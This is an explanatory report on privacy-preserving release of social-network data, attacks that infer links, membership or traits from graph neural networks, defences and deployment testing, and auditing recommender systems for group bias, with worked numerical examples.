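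Withholding a network protects the people in it from all outside readers, but not from snooping employees or theft, and it prevents all outside research. The alternative is to let approved researchers work with the data under supervision.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

D'Silva and colleagues classified nearly 40 methods for releasing private networks, first by the kind of network each can handle, such as one with directions, dates or attributes. They then classified the methods by whom people have to trust with the raw data, what each method protects and under which definition, and how it transforms the data. Only four offered full node-level privacy.

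They also list weak points. An attacker may have planted accounts in the network or hold outside records. The central holder's raw data may leak. Many methods treat links as independent, or allow a small probability, called δ, that the guarantee fails. The deep-learning methods apply differential privacy only to the later layers of the model, because it is hard to isolate one person's influence on a model that repeatedly averages over neighbours.

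One study tested eight methods for edge-level privacy on four social networks of 4,039 to 58,228 people, at twelve privacy budgets from 0.5 to 20. It left out four other methods that lacked usable code, were too slow or had never been made to work. Most of the eight preserved the overall density of links and the rankings of important people fairly well, though small budgets tended to produce too many links. For most methods, however, the communities an algorithm found in the released network matched those in the real network no better than chance, at every budget.

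D'Silva and colleagues then attacked the releases of a Facebook network with 88,234 links. They predicted whether two people had a link, and were right about 60% of the time whatever the privacy budget. This doesn't break the guarantee, which allows an attacker starting from even odds to be right up to 73% of the time at ε = 1. The success is also modest, because only about one pair in 92 in this network has a link. If the test used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, as is usual, and the attack erred equally often on both, about 1.6% of the pairs it flagged in the real network would have a link, compared with 1.1% of random pairs.

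The second attack, from *GRAND* (2024), rebuilds a network from the number of neighbours that each pair of people has in common. It reduced the error in the released networks from about 140% in most cases to between 78.5% and 78.9%. The table by D'Silva and colleagues shows a typical reduction of 44%, although they write that the attack more than halved the error for most protection methods. They attribute the reduction to correlations between links, which the methods treat as independent.

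This may be right, but the scores aren't enough to show it. An attack that draws on the released data should do better at ε = 9 than at ε = 1, and its scores should vary across eight methods that work in different ways. This attack's scores hardly varied. It may have recovered what most social networks have in common and little that is specific to this one. Running it on an unrelated network of the same size would test this. *EdgeRefine* (2026) reports that networks protected by its own method resisted the same attack, but it used different data, so we can't answer the question from these two results.

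The node-level methods were less useful. One deletes each person with a certain probability and adds random people. For a network of 200 people, even at ε = 100, that probability is so close to 1 that the output is essentially random. Another, PrivCom, produced far too many links. A re-identification attack matched about 50% of the real links in its output, but the matched links were only 1% of all links in the two networks combined. Together, these figures imply that PrivCom had linked about half of all possible pairs, so any guess would have matched about half the real links. The most useful method, PrivDPR, preserved most properties, and the attack matched less than 0.4% of the links, but PrivDPR needs too much graphics memory for large networks.

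### When links give one another away

Edge-level noise hides a link's direct effect on a published statistic, but an attacker who understands how the network forms may still infer the link. Hehir and colleagues give the example of a beehive-like colony with two queens, where all other pairs of insects are more likely to cooperate if the queens do. Suppose the chance is 60% when the queens cooperate and 50% when they don't. Among 1,000 insects, about 300,000 pairs cooperate in the first case and about 250,000 in the second. Publishing the total with edge-level noise at ε = 1 adds an error of only one or two, so the attacker can tell whether the queens cooperate.

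In a social network, a link between two separate communities can lead to many more links between them, and friends resemble one another. *Private Graph Data Release* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which an attacker used a user's friends with similar interests to infer sensitive information about that user from noisy answers.

In some cases, researchers can calculate how much protection remains. Hehir and colleagues prove that if links form independently, edge-level privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one link to the stated ε. If the presence of one link changes the probability of the rest of the network by at most a factor of e^α, the limit is ε + α. In the insect example, α grows without bound as the colony grows. For tables of data about people, *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) shows that the limit is 2ε for identical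 twins and can rise to nε for n perfectly correlated people.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that these cases rest on a misreading of the guarantee. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, describe Ada and her son Byron, who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer reveals something about Ada's health, so an attacker can learn about Ada from both records. But the effect of Ada's own record on the published result stays within ε, however closely the two are related. Differential privacy limits only this effect, so someone may still infer facts about Ada from other data. Likewise, if a data holder deleted the link between the queens from its data, someone could still infer the secret from the rest of the colony.

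This reply is mathematically sound, but it is harder to apply to edges than to people. A person can decide whether to join a survey, but a friendship belongs to two people, and it is unclear which of them would withhold it. Hehir and colleagues consider node-level privacy a better fit, because a person can choose to stay out of a network. They also show that influential papers make the stronger claim that edge-level privacy stops an attacker from detecting a link. A data holder should claim only that including one link, or one person, adds little to the risk.

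### Copied records and large budgets

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that even when no record in a synthetic dataset is real, an attacker may still be able to identify who was in the original data, infer a person's hidden traits or recover whole original records. It also warns that a generator may need to memorise unusual cases to be very accurate. In a network, the unusual cases include the most connected people, who are already the easiest to recognise.

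*Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) tests three kinds of attack on AI models that generate networks. The first rebuilds networks from the training data, and the second infers their general properties. The third finds out whether a particular network was in the training data by giving that network to the model and comparing the synthetic networks it returns. The test data were collections of small networks, such as molecules and film casts, so a successful attack exposes a whole network. This would expose a person if each network were one person's circle of friends.

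These attacks need access to the generator, so a holder should publish the synthetic network and keep the generator private. Some risk remains, as *Finding Connections* (2026) describes a broad class of attacks that need only the published data. It also reports that few researchers have studied such attacks on data spread over several linked tables. If a synthetic network is built only from noisy statistics, the privacy budget limits what it can reveal about the real records, because the generator never uses them directly.

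The privacy budget ε must be small for the guarantee to provide much protection. At ε = 9, an attacker who thought a link had a 1% chance of existing could become 99% sure, and at ε = 20 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Much of the good accuracy in published comparisons comes from the upper end of this range. ε is a worst-case limit, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but a data holder who relies on this at ε = 9 is relying on attack tests, just like someone who only deleted links.

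### The case for careful traditional de-identification

The best argument for altering links is that it addresses identification directly and leaves a usable network. De Jong and colleagues note that recipients can run any analysis on a k-anonymous network. Edge-level noise does not aim to stop re-identification. *PrivGraph* (2023), which presents an edge-level method, describes matching a released network against another one as a separate problem. Node-level noise does address that problem, but most current methods that use it to release whole networks destroy too much of the structure.

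Realistic assumptions about the attacker also help. In their 2026 study of attackers with inexact knowledge, de Jong and colleagues deleted up to 5% of the links from 12 real networks, choosing at each step the links whose removal helped anonymity most. If the attacker's figures could be off by 10%, at least 99% of people in every network had a lookalike. Average path length and community structure typically changed by less than 5%. The list of the most central people changed more, even when the researchers deleted links at random.

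The test covered only networks small enough for the method to finish within three hours. It also kept the study's generous assumptions that one lookalike is enough protection and that the attacker knows only a person's degree and triangle count. An attacker with seeds and an older copy of the network would know far more. K-anonymity also does not limit the damage if the holder later publishes a second version of the network.

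Traditional methods are defensible when the recipients are known, have signed an agreement and are unlikely to hold a matching network. They are poorly suited to releasing a sensitive network on the open internet, because the publisher can't know who will attack it or with what. Adding noise with a formal privacy guarantee suits open release better, but mainly for statistics and for synthetic networks built from them.

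### Choosing a method

The intended use usually decides the method, because it determines how much detail has to survive:

| Intended use | Method | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A few figures chosen in advance | Statistics with node-level noise and a cap on links | Every other question |
| Simulating how a disease or rumour spreads | Synthetic networks made from such statistics | Any pattern nobody measured |
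| Teaching or testing software | A synthetic network with a very small budget | Realistic detail |
| Open-ended research by known recipients | No names, some links deleted, attack tests before release | Some accuracy about central people |
| Finding communities, central people or particular links | Supervised access, with no public copy | Freedom to copy and share |
| Studying links that are already public, such as citations | The public links as they are, without the secret ones | The secret links |

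If more than one row fits, the holder should choose the one that reveals less. The holder should also consider whether the links are sensitive or only the identities. Edge-level noise may be enough if the network's members are public and only their individual links are secret. If membership is also secret, only node-level privacy protects it.

Too much protection distorts simple statistics, such as the average number of links per person. To find the cause, the holder can run the whole process once without noise, as Hod and colleagues did. If the statistics are still wrong, the fault lies in the cap or the model, and a larger privacy budget won't help. The holder can also run the process on a different network of the same size. If the output looks much the same, it reflects the method's assumptions rather than the data. The holder should keep these comparisons private, because exact accuracy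 figures also reveal something about the original network.

A release is probably under-protected if the matching attack, run against an older copy, spreads well beyond its seeds, or if an attack does clearly better on the release than on an unrelated network. The documentation may also reveal the problem, for example by stating an edge-level ε while claiming that people are protected, or by listing a privacy budget for each release but no total. If a synthetic network contains someone with exactly as many links as the best-known member of the real network, the generator has probably copied that person.

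## Measuring and limiting what a model trained on a network leaks

Even if a data holder keeps a network private and lets outsiders use only a model trained on it, the model's answers can reveal who is linked to whom and whose records it was trained on. Most research assumes black-box access, meaning that an attacker can send queries and read the predictions but cannot see the model's internal numbers.

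| What the attacker infers | What the attacker needs besides predictions | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two nodes are linked | Nothing, though some known links or features help | How well linked pairs rank above unlinked ones |
| All links in part of the network | Node features and the approximate number of links | Overlap between guessed and real links |
| Whether a node was in the training data | Similar data on which to train comparison models | Share of members found at a low rate of false alarms |
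| A hidden trait of a node | Its other traits, and sometimes its neighbours' | Share of correct guesses, compared with guesses made without the model |

### Inferring a link from two predictions

Each layer of a graph neural network mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Suppose Ivo posts eight times a week, Jana posts twice, and each is the other's only friend. After one layer that averages the two values, both have the value five, so the model gives them the same prediction. Most people have several friends, which weakens the effect, but linked people still tend to get more similar predictions than strangers.

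The simplest attack measures that similarity. Suppose the model sorts users into two classes and returns a probability for each class. Ivo gets (0.90, 0.10) and Jana gets (0.85, 0.15). The Manhattan distance between them is the sum of the differences, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Karl gets (0.20, 0.80), which is 1.40 from Ivo. The attacker guesses that a pair is linked if the distance is below a threshold, and a tester checks the guesses against known links. With a fourth user, Lena, at (0.80, 0.20), there are six pairs:

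| Pair | Distance | Guess at a threshold of 0.50 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo and Jana | 0.10 | Linked | Linked |
| Jana and Lena | 0.10 | Linked | Linked |
| Ivo and Lena | 0.20 | Linked | Not linked |
| Karl and Lena | 1.20 | Not linked | Linked |
| Jana and Karl | 1.30 | Not linked | Not linked |
| Ivo and Karl | 1.40 | Not linked | Not linked |

Precision and recall are both two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 removes the wrong guess, which raises precision to 100% and leaves recall unchanged. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of known pairs and score it on another, because a threshold scored on the same pairs used to choose it will look better than it is.

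Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 50%. In *GRID*, Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested eight attackers, one for each combination of three kinds of extra knowledge: some node features, some of the links, and a similar dataset to practise on. An attacker with some features and some links reached an AUC of 96% to 98% on three citation networks. An attack that used only the predictions for each pair reached 81% to 85% against a different type of graph neural network.

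As with the link predictions on released Facebook networks, the attacker's precision is much lower when unlinked pairs are as common as in a real network. On Cora, a small citation network used in many of these studies, the better-informed attacker had a precision of 88% and a recall of 93%. If the test had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, those scores would mean that the attacker wrongly flagged about 13% of the unlinked pairs. But Cora's 2,708 papers form 3.7 million possible pairs, of which only about 5,300 are linked. At the same threshold, the attacker would find about 4,900 real links and flag about 470,000 false ones, a precision of 1%. A stricter threshold would do better, and testers should report precision at the network's true rate of links.

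An influence attack avoids much of this problem by changing the network and checking whether a prediction changes. To find out whether Ivo and Jana are linked, the attacker adds an account linked to Ivo and notes the model's prediction for it. The attacker then links a second account to Jana and queries the first account again. If the prediction changes by more than a threshold, the attacker concludes that Ivo and Jana are linked, because the second account's effect passed from Jana to Ivo. Lou and colleagues point out that an ordinary user who follows Ivo between the two queries would cause a similar change and lead the attacker to a wrong conclusion. The attack also works only on models that accept new nodes.

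### Rebuilding a whole neighbourhood

Fu and Chen (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, extended link inference to a network's structure, or topology. They trained models on several networks, including Cora and LastFM, a social network of music listeners, and attacked groups of 100 nodes. The attacker knew the nodes' features and the exact number of links in each group. To guess the links, the attacker ranked all 4,950 pairs of nodes and took that number of pairs from the top.

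Fu and Chen scored each guessed network by dividing the number of links it shared with the real network by the number of links that appeared in either. The influence attack scored 100% on every network in their main comparison, so it found every link and guessed no false ones. Ranking pairs by similarity scored 28% on Cora and 25% on LastFM. Since the attacker guessed exactly as many links as the real network had, about 44% and 40% of those guesses were right.

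Knowing the exact number of links helped the attack, as did targeting a tightly connected group, where linked pairs are much more common than in the whole network. But an attacker interested in one school or company would choose such a group anyway. If links are secret, a perfect score on 100 nodes is a much stronger warning than a high AUC on a sample of pairs.

### Finding out who was in the training data

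Membership in a training set can be sensitive even when everything else about a person is public. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a platform that trains a mental-health classifier on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable. Anyone who learns that a user was in the training set learns that the platform flagged them.

Models often assign a higher probability to the right answer for people they were trained on. To measure this difference, an attacker trains a shadow model, a copy of the target built on data the attacker controls. The attacker knows who was in its training data, so they can train a classifier to tell members from non-members using the shadow model's predictions. They then apply the classifier to the target's predictions.

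Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, compare each person with themselves. They train several shadow models on samples of the wider network. In the simpler of their two attacks, BASE, the odds that someone was a member are

odds after = odds before × (target model's probability for the true class ÷ shadow models' average probability for it)

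If the target model gives Ivo's true class a probability of 0.90 and the shadow models average 0.60, the ratio is 1.5. This raises an attacker's estimate of the chance that Ivo was in the training data from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 1.5%. The second attack, G-BASE, also uses how Ivo's presence changes the predictions for his neighbours. Both attacks need the wider network, including everyone's features and true classes. Few outsiders have that much data, but an audit should assume a strong attacker.

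The table gives results with eight shadow models for whichever of BASE and G-BASE had the higher AUC. An attacker who guessed at random would have an AUC of 50% and find 1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Network | AUC, classifier attack | AUC, BASE or G-BASE | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69% | 81% | 16% |
| CiteSeer | 73% | 84% | 20% |
| PubMed | 50% | 63% | 5% |
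| Flickr | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| GitHub | 50% | 58% | 3% |

A tester using only the classifier attack would have reported no leakage on the three larger networks. The newer results may also underestimate leakage. With 128 shadow models, LiRA, an attack designed for independent records, identified 36% of members on Cora and 48% on CiteSeer at the same false-alarm rate. Lassila and colleagues consider that many shadow models impractical for large networks, but the holder of a small network can train them.

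As in re-identification, precision depends on how common real matches are among the candidates. When an attack detects 16% of members, 94% of the candidates it flags are members if half of all candidates are, but only 14% if one in 100 is.

How the holder chose the training data also affects the result. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, compared random selection with snowball sampling, which starts with a few people and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. Snowball sampling picks popular people more often, so an attacker could beat chance by guessing that popular people are members, without querying the model. A fair test must include that guess as a baseline. When records are independent, a successful attack can prove that a model's privacy budget ε is larger than its maker says. Khosla shows that this proof does not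 carry over directly to networks, where members and non-members can differ before any training.

Khosla also measured membership advantage, the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. It could rise or fall independently of the gap between a model's accuracy on training nodes and on new ones. Developers often use that gap as a sign of leakage, but a small gap doesn't replace an attack test. The links the attacker could supply with a query had a strong effect, but its direction varied between settings.

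Yıldırım and Khosla add that a single accuracy figure hides differences between people. If the sampling method gives a very popular user an 80% chance of selection, the odds that this user is in the training data are four to one before the attacker sends a query. A different sampling method can remove that part of the risk, but no training method can. If the holder instead trains on a fixed network that includes everyone, and uses the class labels of only some of them, there is no clear line between members and non-members to test.

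### When the neighbours give the answer away

In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a hidden trait, such as whether Karl smokes. Because friends resemble one another, the attacker may not need the model. If three of Karl's four friends smoke, it is reasonable to guess that he does too.

Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, tested how much access to a model improves such guesses. One attack filled in missing values by repeatedly averaging over neighbours. Another also queried the model and kept the values that produced the clearest predictions. When the attacker knew nobody's sensitive values, querying the model made guesses about yes-or-no traits slightly worse, by up to 4%. They concluded that the models generally leaked no more information than such ordinary methods of filling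 in missing data could infer.

Querying the model did help the attacker in some cases. When the attacker already knew half of the sensitive values, querying improved the result by up to 21% on Cora, although the paper's conclusion attributes the same 21% to knowing those values. For numerical traits on PubMed, the attack that queried the model had the lowest error in every setting. These were early attacks on one type of model, so a stronger attack might extract more.

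If the model adds nothing to what an attacker could guess from the traits of Karl's friends, withholding it would not protect him. The defence of differential privacy by Tschantz and colleagues also applies, since an attacker could make the guess without Karl's own record. But an insurer who acts on the guess harms Karl either way, and the argument holds only if the attacker could see his friends' traits without the model. If those traits are private and the model's answers reveal them, the whole improvement over a blind guess counts as leakage.

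A fair test needs three results: the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, the best accuracy an attacker could reach without the model using data they could really obtain, and the accuracy with the model. The difference between the last two is what the model leaks. The second result also matters to someone deciding whether to publish the network itself, because it measures what the published links give away.

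That risk can be large. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, inferred several sensitive traits at once without querying any model. Their attack learned how traits occur together from another network in which they were visible. On one sample of the social network Pokec, it got every trait right for 57% of people, against 22% for random guesses that matched how common each value was. When the other network came from a different province, the figures were 35% and 19%. Separate models for each trait did slightly better in that test, at 37%, so the more elaborate joint method was not essential. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. For a trait that 80% of people share, it is right 68% of the time, while always guessing the common value is right 80% of the time. People with many links, and people whose neighbours shared their traits, were the most exposed.

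### What added text does to leakage

Many networks also contain text, such as profiles or abstracts, and developers increasingly use language models to turn it into features for a graph neural network. In *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this increases leakage. They combined six ways of processing text with seven types of graph neural network, for 42 configurations, and used ten datasets that included citation, shopping and social networks.

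They ran two attacks for each of three targets:

- **Links.** Both attacks compare predictions, one by Manhattan distance and the other by straight-line distance.
- **Labels**, meaning the class a node belongs to. One attack takes a majority vote among the neighbours' labels. The other adds a node linked to the target and reads the model's prediction for it.
- **Membership.** One attack uses a shadow model. The other uses the two highest probabilities from two queries, one with the target's neighbourhood and one without.

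Leakage was generally higher for links, and consistently higher for labels and membership, with language-model features than with simple word-based ones. The choice of language model made little difference for links and labels. He and colleagues also found that richer text features moved linked nodes closer together and unlinked nodes further apart, which would explain the higher link leakage.

Part of the increase may not be leakage from the training data. Papers on the same topic tend to cite each other, so an attacker could guess some links by comparing the abstracts directly. Better text features also improve the model at its intended task of predicting classes, and accuracy on one citation network rose from 55% to 72%. A tester can separate these effects by running the link attack on the text features alone and by training a second model without the links in question. The main tests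 used older language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so the audit provides little evidence about how much today's models would add.

### Noise in the averages, the training or the answers

A developer can add noise at several points. Noisy aggregation adds it each time the model combines the values of a node's neighbours, which limits the effect of any one link. If the noise added to a sum has a standard deviation of two, the error in the average is about 0.5 for someone with four friends and 0.005 for someone with 400. Accuracy therefore falls more in sparse networks such as Cora, where papers have about four links each.

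Fu and Chen compared GAP, which adds noise in this way, with five other methods that protect individual links, all at ε = 7. The table shows the influence attack's score and the model's accuracy at classifying nodes.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Cora: attack | Cora: accuracy | LastFM: attack | LastFM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 100% | 83% | 100% | 82% |
| EdgeRand | Links, before training | 96% | 74% | 99% | 70% |
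| LapEdge | Links, before training | 72% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Eclipse | A simplified version of the links | 30% | 72% | 21% | 74% |
| LPGNet | Counts of links to each cluster | 17% | 70% | 14% | 57% |
| PrivGraph | Links within and between communities | 13% | 44% | 14% | 47% |
| GAP | Averages over neighbours | 1% | 59% | 4% | 68% |

Fu and Chen conclude that none of the six is satisfactory. GAP's 59% on Cora is far better than chance because Cora has seven classes, although Fu and Chen compare it to guessing between two. GAP still loses 24 percentage points, which would rule out many uses. Eclipse loses 11 points on Cora and 8 on LastFM, but the influence attack still gets nearly half its guesses right on Cora.

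EdgeRand protects links poorly because its privacy budget, ε = 7, is large. A budget of that size would let an attacker's confidence that a link exists grow from 1% to 92%. If EdgeRand uses the standard rule, it switches about one pair of nodes in 1,100 between linked and unlinked. That is four or five changes in a group of 100 nodes, so the attacker gets almost all the real links. Across all of Cora, the same rule adds about 3,300 false links to the 5,300 real ones, which may explain the lost accuracy.

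Protecting a whole person is harder because, in a graph neural network, a person's data also enter the calculations for their neighbours. With two layers and at most 50 links per person, one person can affect the calculations for 2,501 people. Differentially private training usually limits how far each record can change the model at each step, then adds noise to hide that change, but here limiting the effect of a person's own record is not enough. Fu and Chen left this level of protection out of their comparison because it is so difficult. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding noise to each node's text features before training, at ε = 5, weakened link, label and membership attacks to varying degrees, with a significant loss of accuracy.

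The developer can also change the model's answers instead of the model. GRID, proposed by Lou and colleagues, adds noise until the answers for linked nodes are no more alike than those for nodes a few steps apart, without changing anyone's most likely class. In the earlier example, the largest change in their main tests could move Jana from (0.85, 0.15) to (0.65, 0.35), which keeps her in the same class but increases her distance from Ivo from 0.10 to 0.50. Noise on both ends of a link tends to cancel out, so GRID changes only a subset of nodes that covers the links.

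On Cora, this reduced the AUC of the better-informed link attack from 96% to 70%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 85%. The unchanged accuracy is a little misleading because the probabilities are distorted, which affects anyone who relies on them, for instance to decide which cases need a human check. GRID's formal guarantee covers only the predicted class, not privacy. Returning only the predicted class would also hide the distances, but Lassila and colleagues list a membership attack that needs only that class.

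Fu and Chen's defence, PGR, replaces the training network. It starts with no links and adds invented ones one at a time. At each step it considers only pairs with no real link and chooses the one that most improves the model. The final model never trains on a real link, and its accuracy fell by at most 0.1%. However, PGR has no formal guarantee, because the developer uses a model trained on the real links to guide the choice of invented ones. An attacker who recovers an invented link also learns that the two people are not linked, although an attack built to exploit this gained little. Fu and Chen also describe a version with edge-level differential privacy.

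### Running the test and deciding whether to deploy

The tester first needs to establish what an outsider can send and receive, such as probabilities or only classes, whether they can add accounts, and which links the model uses when it answers. *Lethe* (2026), which tests whether a model has really forgotten deleted links, queries the model with a network from which those links are missing, because leaving them in would affect the predictions directly and inflate the attack's score. A tester who wants to know what the model memorised should do the same. If the live service uses the full private network to answer queries, the tester should also attack it in that form, since that is the form outsiders will attack.

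The data holder knows the true links and members, so it can score every attack exactly. For links, it should run both a similarity attack and an influence attack, and include unlinked pairs who share a friend, because they are the hardest to tell from linked ones. For membership, it should train as many shadow models as it can, using the same sampling method as for the real model. Measuring very low false-alarm rates requires many non-members. Cora has only 2,708 nodes, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows at most two false alarms, and results at that rate vary a lot between runs. The data holder should also report results by number of links and by group, since leakage can be uneven.

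Each attack also needs a baseline that shows how well an attacker could do without the leak. For links, the baseline is the same attack on a model trained without the tested links. For membership, it is a guess from popularity and other public facts. For traits, it is a guess from the data an attacker already has. If the attack does no better than its baseline, the model is not the main source of the risk.

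If the links are secret and outsiders can add accounts, an influence attack that recovers most of a neighbourhood should stop a deployment. So should a membership attack whose most confident accusations would usually be right at a realistic rate of members. On Cora, LiRA with 128 shadow models found 20% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if only one candidate in 100 were a member, 67% of its accusations would be right, which is too many for a system like the mental-health classifier. On GitHub, G-BASE with eight shadow models found 0.65% of members at the same false-alarm rate, so only 6% of its accusations would be right at the same rate of members. That could be acceptable if stronger attacks gave similar results.

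If a model fails the test, the holder can stop accepting new accounts in queries, return only predicted classes, or limit access to known users, then run the attacks again. If the only version that passes is too inaccurate to be useful, the holder should not deploy it. The holder also needs to repeat the test after retraining the model or changing what it returns, and whenever a stronger attack appears.

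## Auditing recommendations on social networks and review platforms for bias

A model that withstands every attack a privacy tester runs can still serve one group of people worse than another. A bias audit measures how a system treats different groups against a stated baseline. On social networks and review sites, the system is usually a recommender, the software that picks which accounts, posts or businesses each user sees.

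### Where the skew comes from

Differences in who joins a platform and who posts on it can skew recommendations before any ranking happens. If few nurses post on LinkedIn, few nurses' posts can appear in anyone's feed, even if the ranking is unbiased.

Bias can also enter through the links people make. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, describes a study of Instagram by Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to do so on women's photos as on men's, so homophily can differ between groups.

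In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) studied Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which often suggested accounts followed by the accounts a user already followed. They proved that in a randomly wired network, the chance that such a rule suggests an account is roughly its number of followers divided by the total number of follows. In such a network, an account with 5,000 followers therefore gets about ten times as many suggestions as one with 500. Without the feature, popular accounts grew less than in proportion to their size, so the suggestions gave them an additional advantage. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts.

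Twitter rolled out its follow recommendations within about a week in the summer of 2010, so Su and colleagues could compare the four weeks before with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new ones about 50% faster than before, and accounts with fewer than 10,000 about 15% faster, which widened the gap between them. The comparison had no control group, though Twitter released no other major product at the time.

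Finally, each accepted suggestion becomes a new link that the recommender learns from. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could at first make follower counts more equal and later make them much less equal. The effects could persist after the suggestions stopped. An audit that covers only the first weeks after a launch can therefore find that a recommender reduces inequality when it later increases it.

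### How group size and homophily push a minority down

Group size and homophily are enough to produce a gap. Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts, 200 of them in a minority group, and each account follows ten others. Members of both groups are four times as likely to follow a given member of their own group as a given member of the other.

Suppose a network has 200 minority accounts and 800 majority accounts, each account follows 10 others, and everyone is four times as likely to follow any given member of their own group as any given member of the other. Majority members then send 5.9% of their follows to the minority (200 ÷ (200 + 4 × 800)). Minority members send half of theirs to the majority, because the majority is four times as large, which cancels the preference. The minority makes up 20% of accounts but receives 14.7% of follows (1,471 of 10,000). Its members have 7.4 followers on average,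 compared with 10.7 for the majority.

If the site now picks suggestions by taking two random steps along these follows, 12.4% of suggestions go to the minority. If every user accepts ten of them, the minority's share of the next round falls to about 11%. In this example, all users post equally good material, and the software has no record of who belongs to which group.

*Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) argues that homophily, the tendency to link within one's own group, affects how minorities rank by number of links. Stoica and colleagues applied this argument to recommenders, and The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes their model. In it, newcomers join one at a time and either pick an account at random or copy someone else's link, which favours popular accounts. They always accept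 a link within their own group but accept a link to the other group only with a fixed probability. The minority's share of links settles below its share of the population, and lower still when some newcomers instead follow suggestions of accounts two links away.

Women were the majority in the Instagram data, at 54% of about 550,000 accounts, but they made up 48% of the accounts that had drawn at least ten likes or comments. Stoica and colleagues simulated two common recommenders on these data, which predate Instagram's own suggestions. Women made up 36% of the accounts suggested at least ten times under one recommender and 30% under the other, because men's stronger preference for men outweighed women's majority.

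A reader of The Morning Paper objected that men's pictures might have been better. That could explain the 48%, but it doesn't easily explain the further drop, since both counts covered the same accounts and pictures.

In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) generated networks of 2,000 accounts with different group sizes and levels of homophily. They ranked the accounts with Who to Follow and with PageRank, which ranks a node highly if highly ranked nodes link to it. The minority was often under-represented near the top when the majority preferred to link to its own members, and over-represented when the majority preferred to link to the minority. When accounts preferred to link to popular accounts, regardless of group, a few individuals dominated the ranking, but neither group had an advantage.

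A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% of the ranking usually stayed under-represented until the list included about 80% of everyone. The model assumes that all members of a group behave alike. In two of the four real networks that Espín-Noboa and colleagues examined, popularity alone explained the ranking best.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applied five recommenders repeatedly to synthetic networks and found that they could reduce a minority's visibility, especially when each group preferred to link to the other. This may fit with the earlier result, because a minority that starts out over-represented has more to lose. But in a 2024 Twitter experiment with automated accounts, Duskin and colleagues found that accounts that ignored Who to Follow ended up with more uniform networks than accounts that used it. Homophily in the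 links doesn't prove that a particular recommender makes matters worse, so an auditor has to measure the recommender's output.

### Three measures and one list

Suppose the same site publishes a list of 100 recommended accounts, eight of which belong to the minority. The simplest measure is the selection rate:

selection rate of a group = its members on the list ÷ all its members

The list includes 8 of the 200 minority accounts (4%) and 92 of the 800 majority accounts (11.5%), so a minority account is about a third as likely as a majority account to be included (a ratio of 0.35).

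Selection rates ignore position, and users look at the top of a list far more than the bottom. Exposure, in the sense used in ranking research, takes this into account:

share of exposure of a group = position weights of its entries ÷ position weights of all entries

Auditors commonly use a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + position), under which position 10 is worth 29% of position 1, or the steeper 1 ÷ position, under which it is worth 10%. The choice matters a great deal:

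| Positions of the eight minority accounts | Share of exposure, 1 ÷ log₂(1 + position) | Share of exposure, 1 ÷ position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 18.9% | 52.4% |
| 93 to 100 | 5.8% | 1.6% |

With the gentler weight, eight accounts at the top give the minority a share of exposure almost equal to its 20% share of the population. With the steeper one, they give it more than half of all exposure. The weight should match how far users of this list actually scroll, which the platform can estimate from its logs. However, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender based on the platform's own records, warns that logged exposure is not total exposure and that clicks only partly capture attention.

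A third measure compares how well the recommender predicts links to each group:

recall gap = share of new links to group A that the model predicted − the same share for group B

Suppose users later follow 500 majority accounts and 100 minority accounts that they found on their own, and the model had ranked 150 of the majority accounts and 15 of the minority accounts among its likely links. Its recall is 30% for the majority and 15% for the minority, a gap of 15 percentage points. This measure doesn't depend on the size of each group, but any skew in which accounts users had the chance to find will also skew the measure.

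### The baseline decides the verdict

The ratio of 0.35 compares the list with everyone on the site. An auditor could instead count only accounts that posted in the past month, or only those that users rated highly. Suppose that all 100 listed accounts meet both conditions:

| Candidates | Minority | Majority | Minority rate | Majority rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 800 | 4.0% | 11.5% | 0.35 |
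| Active accounts | 60 | 540 | 13.3% | 17.0% | 0.78 |
| Highly rated accounts | 25 | 375 | 32.0% | 24.5% | 1.30 |

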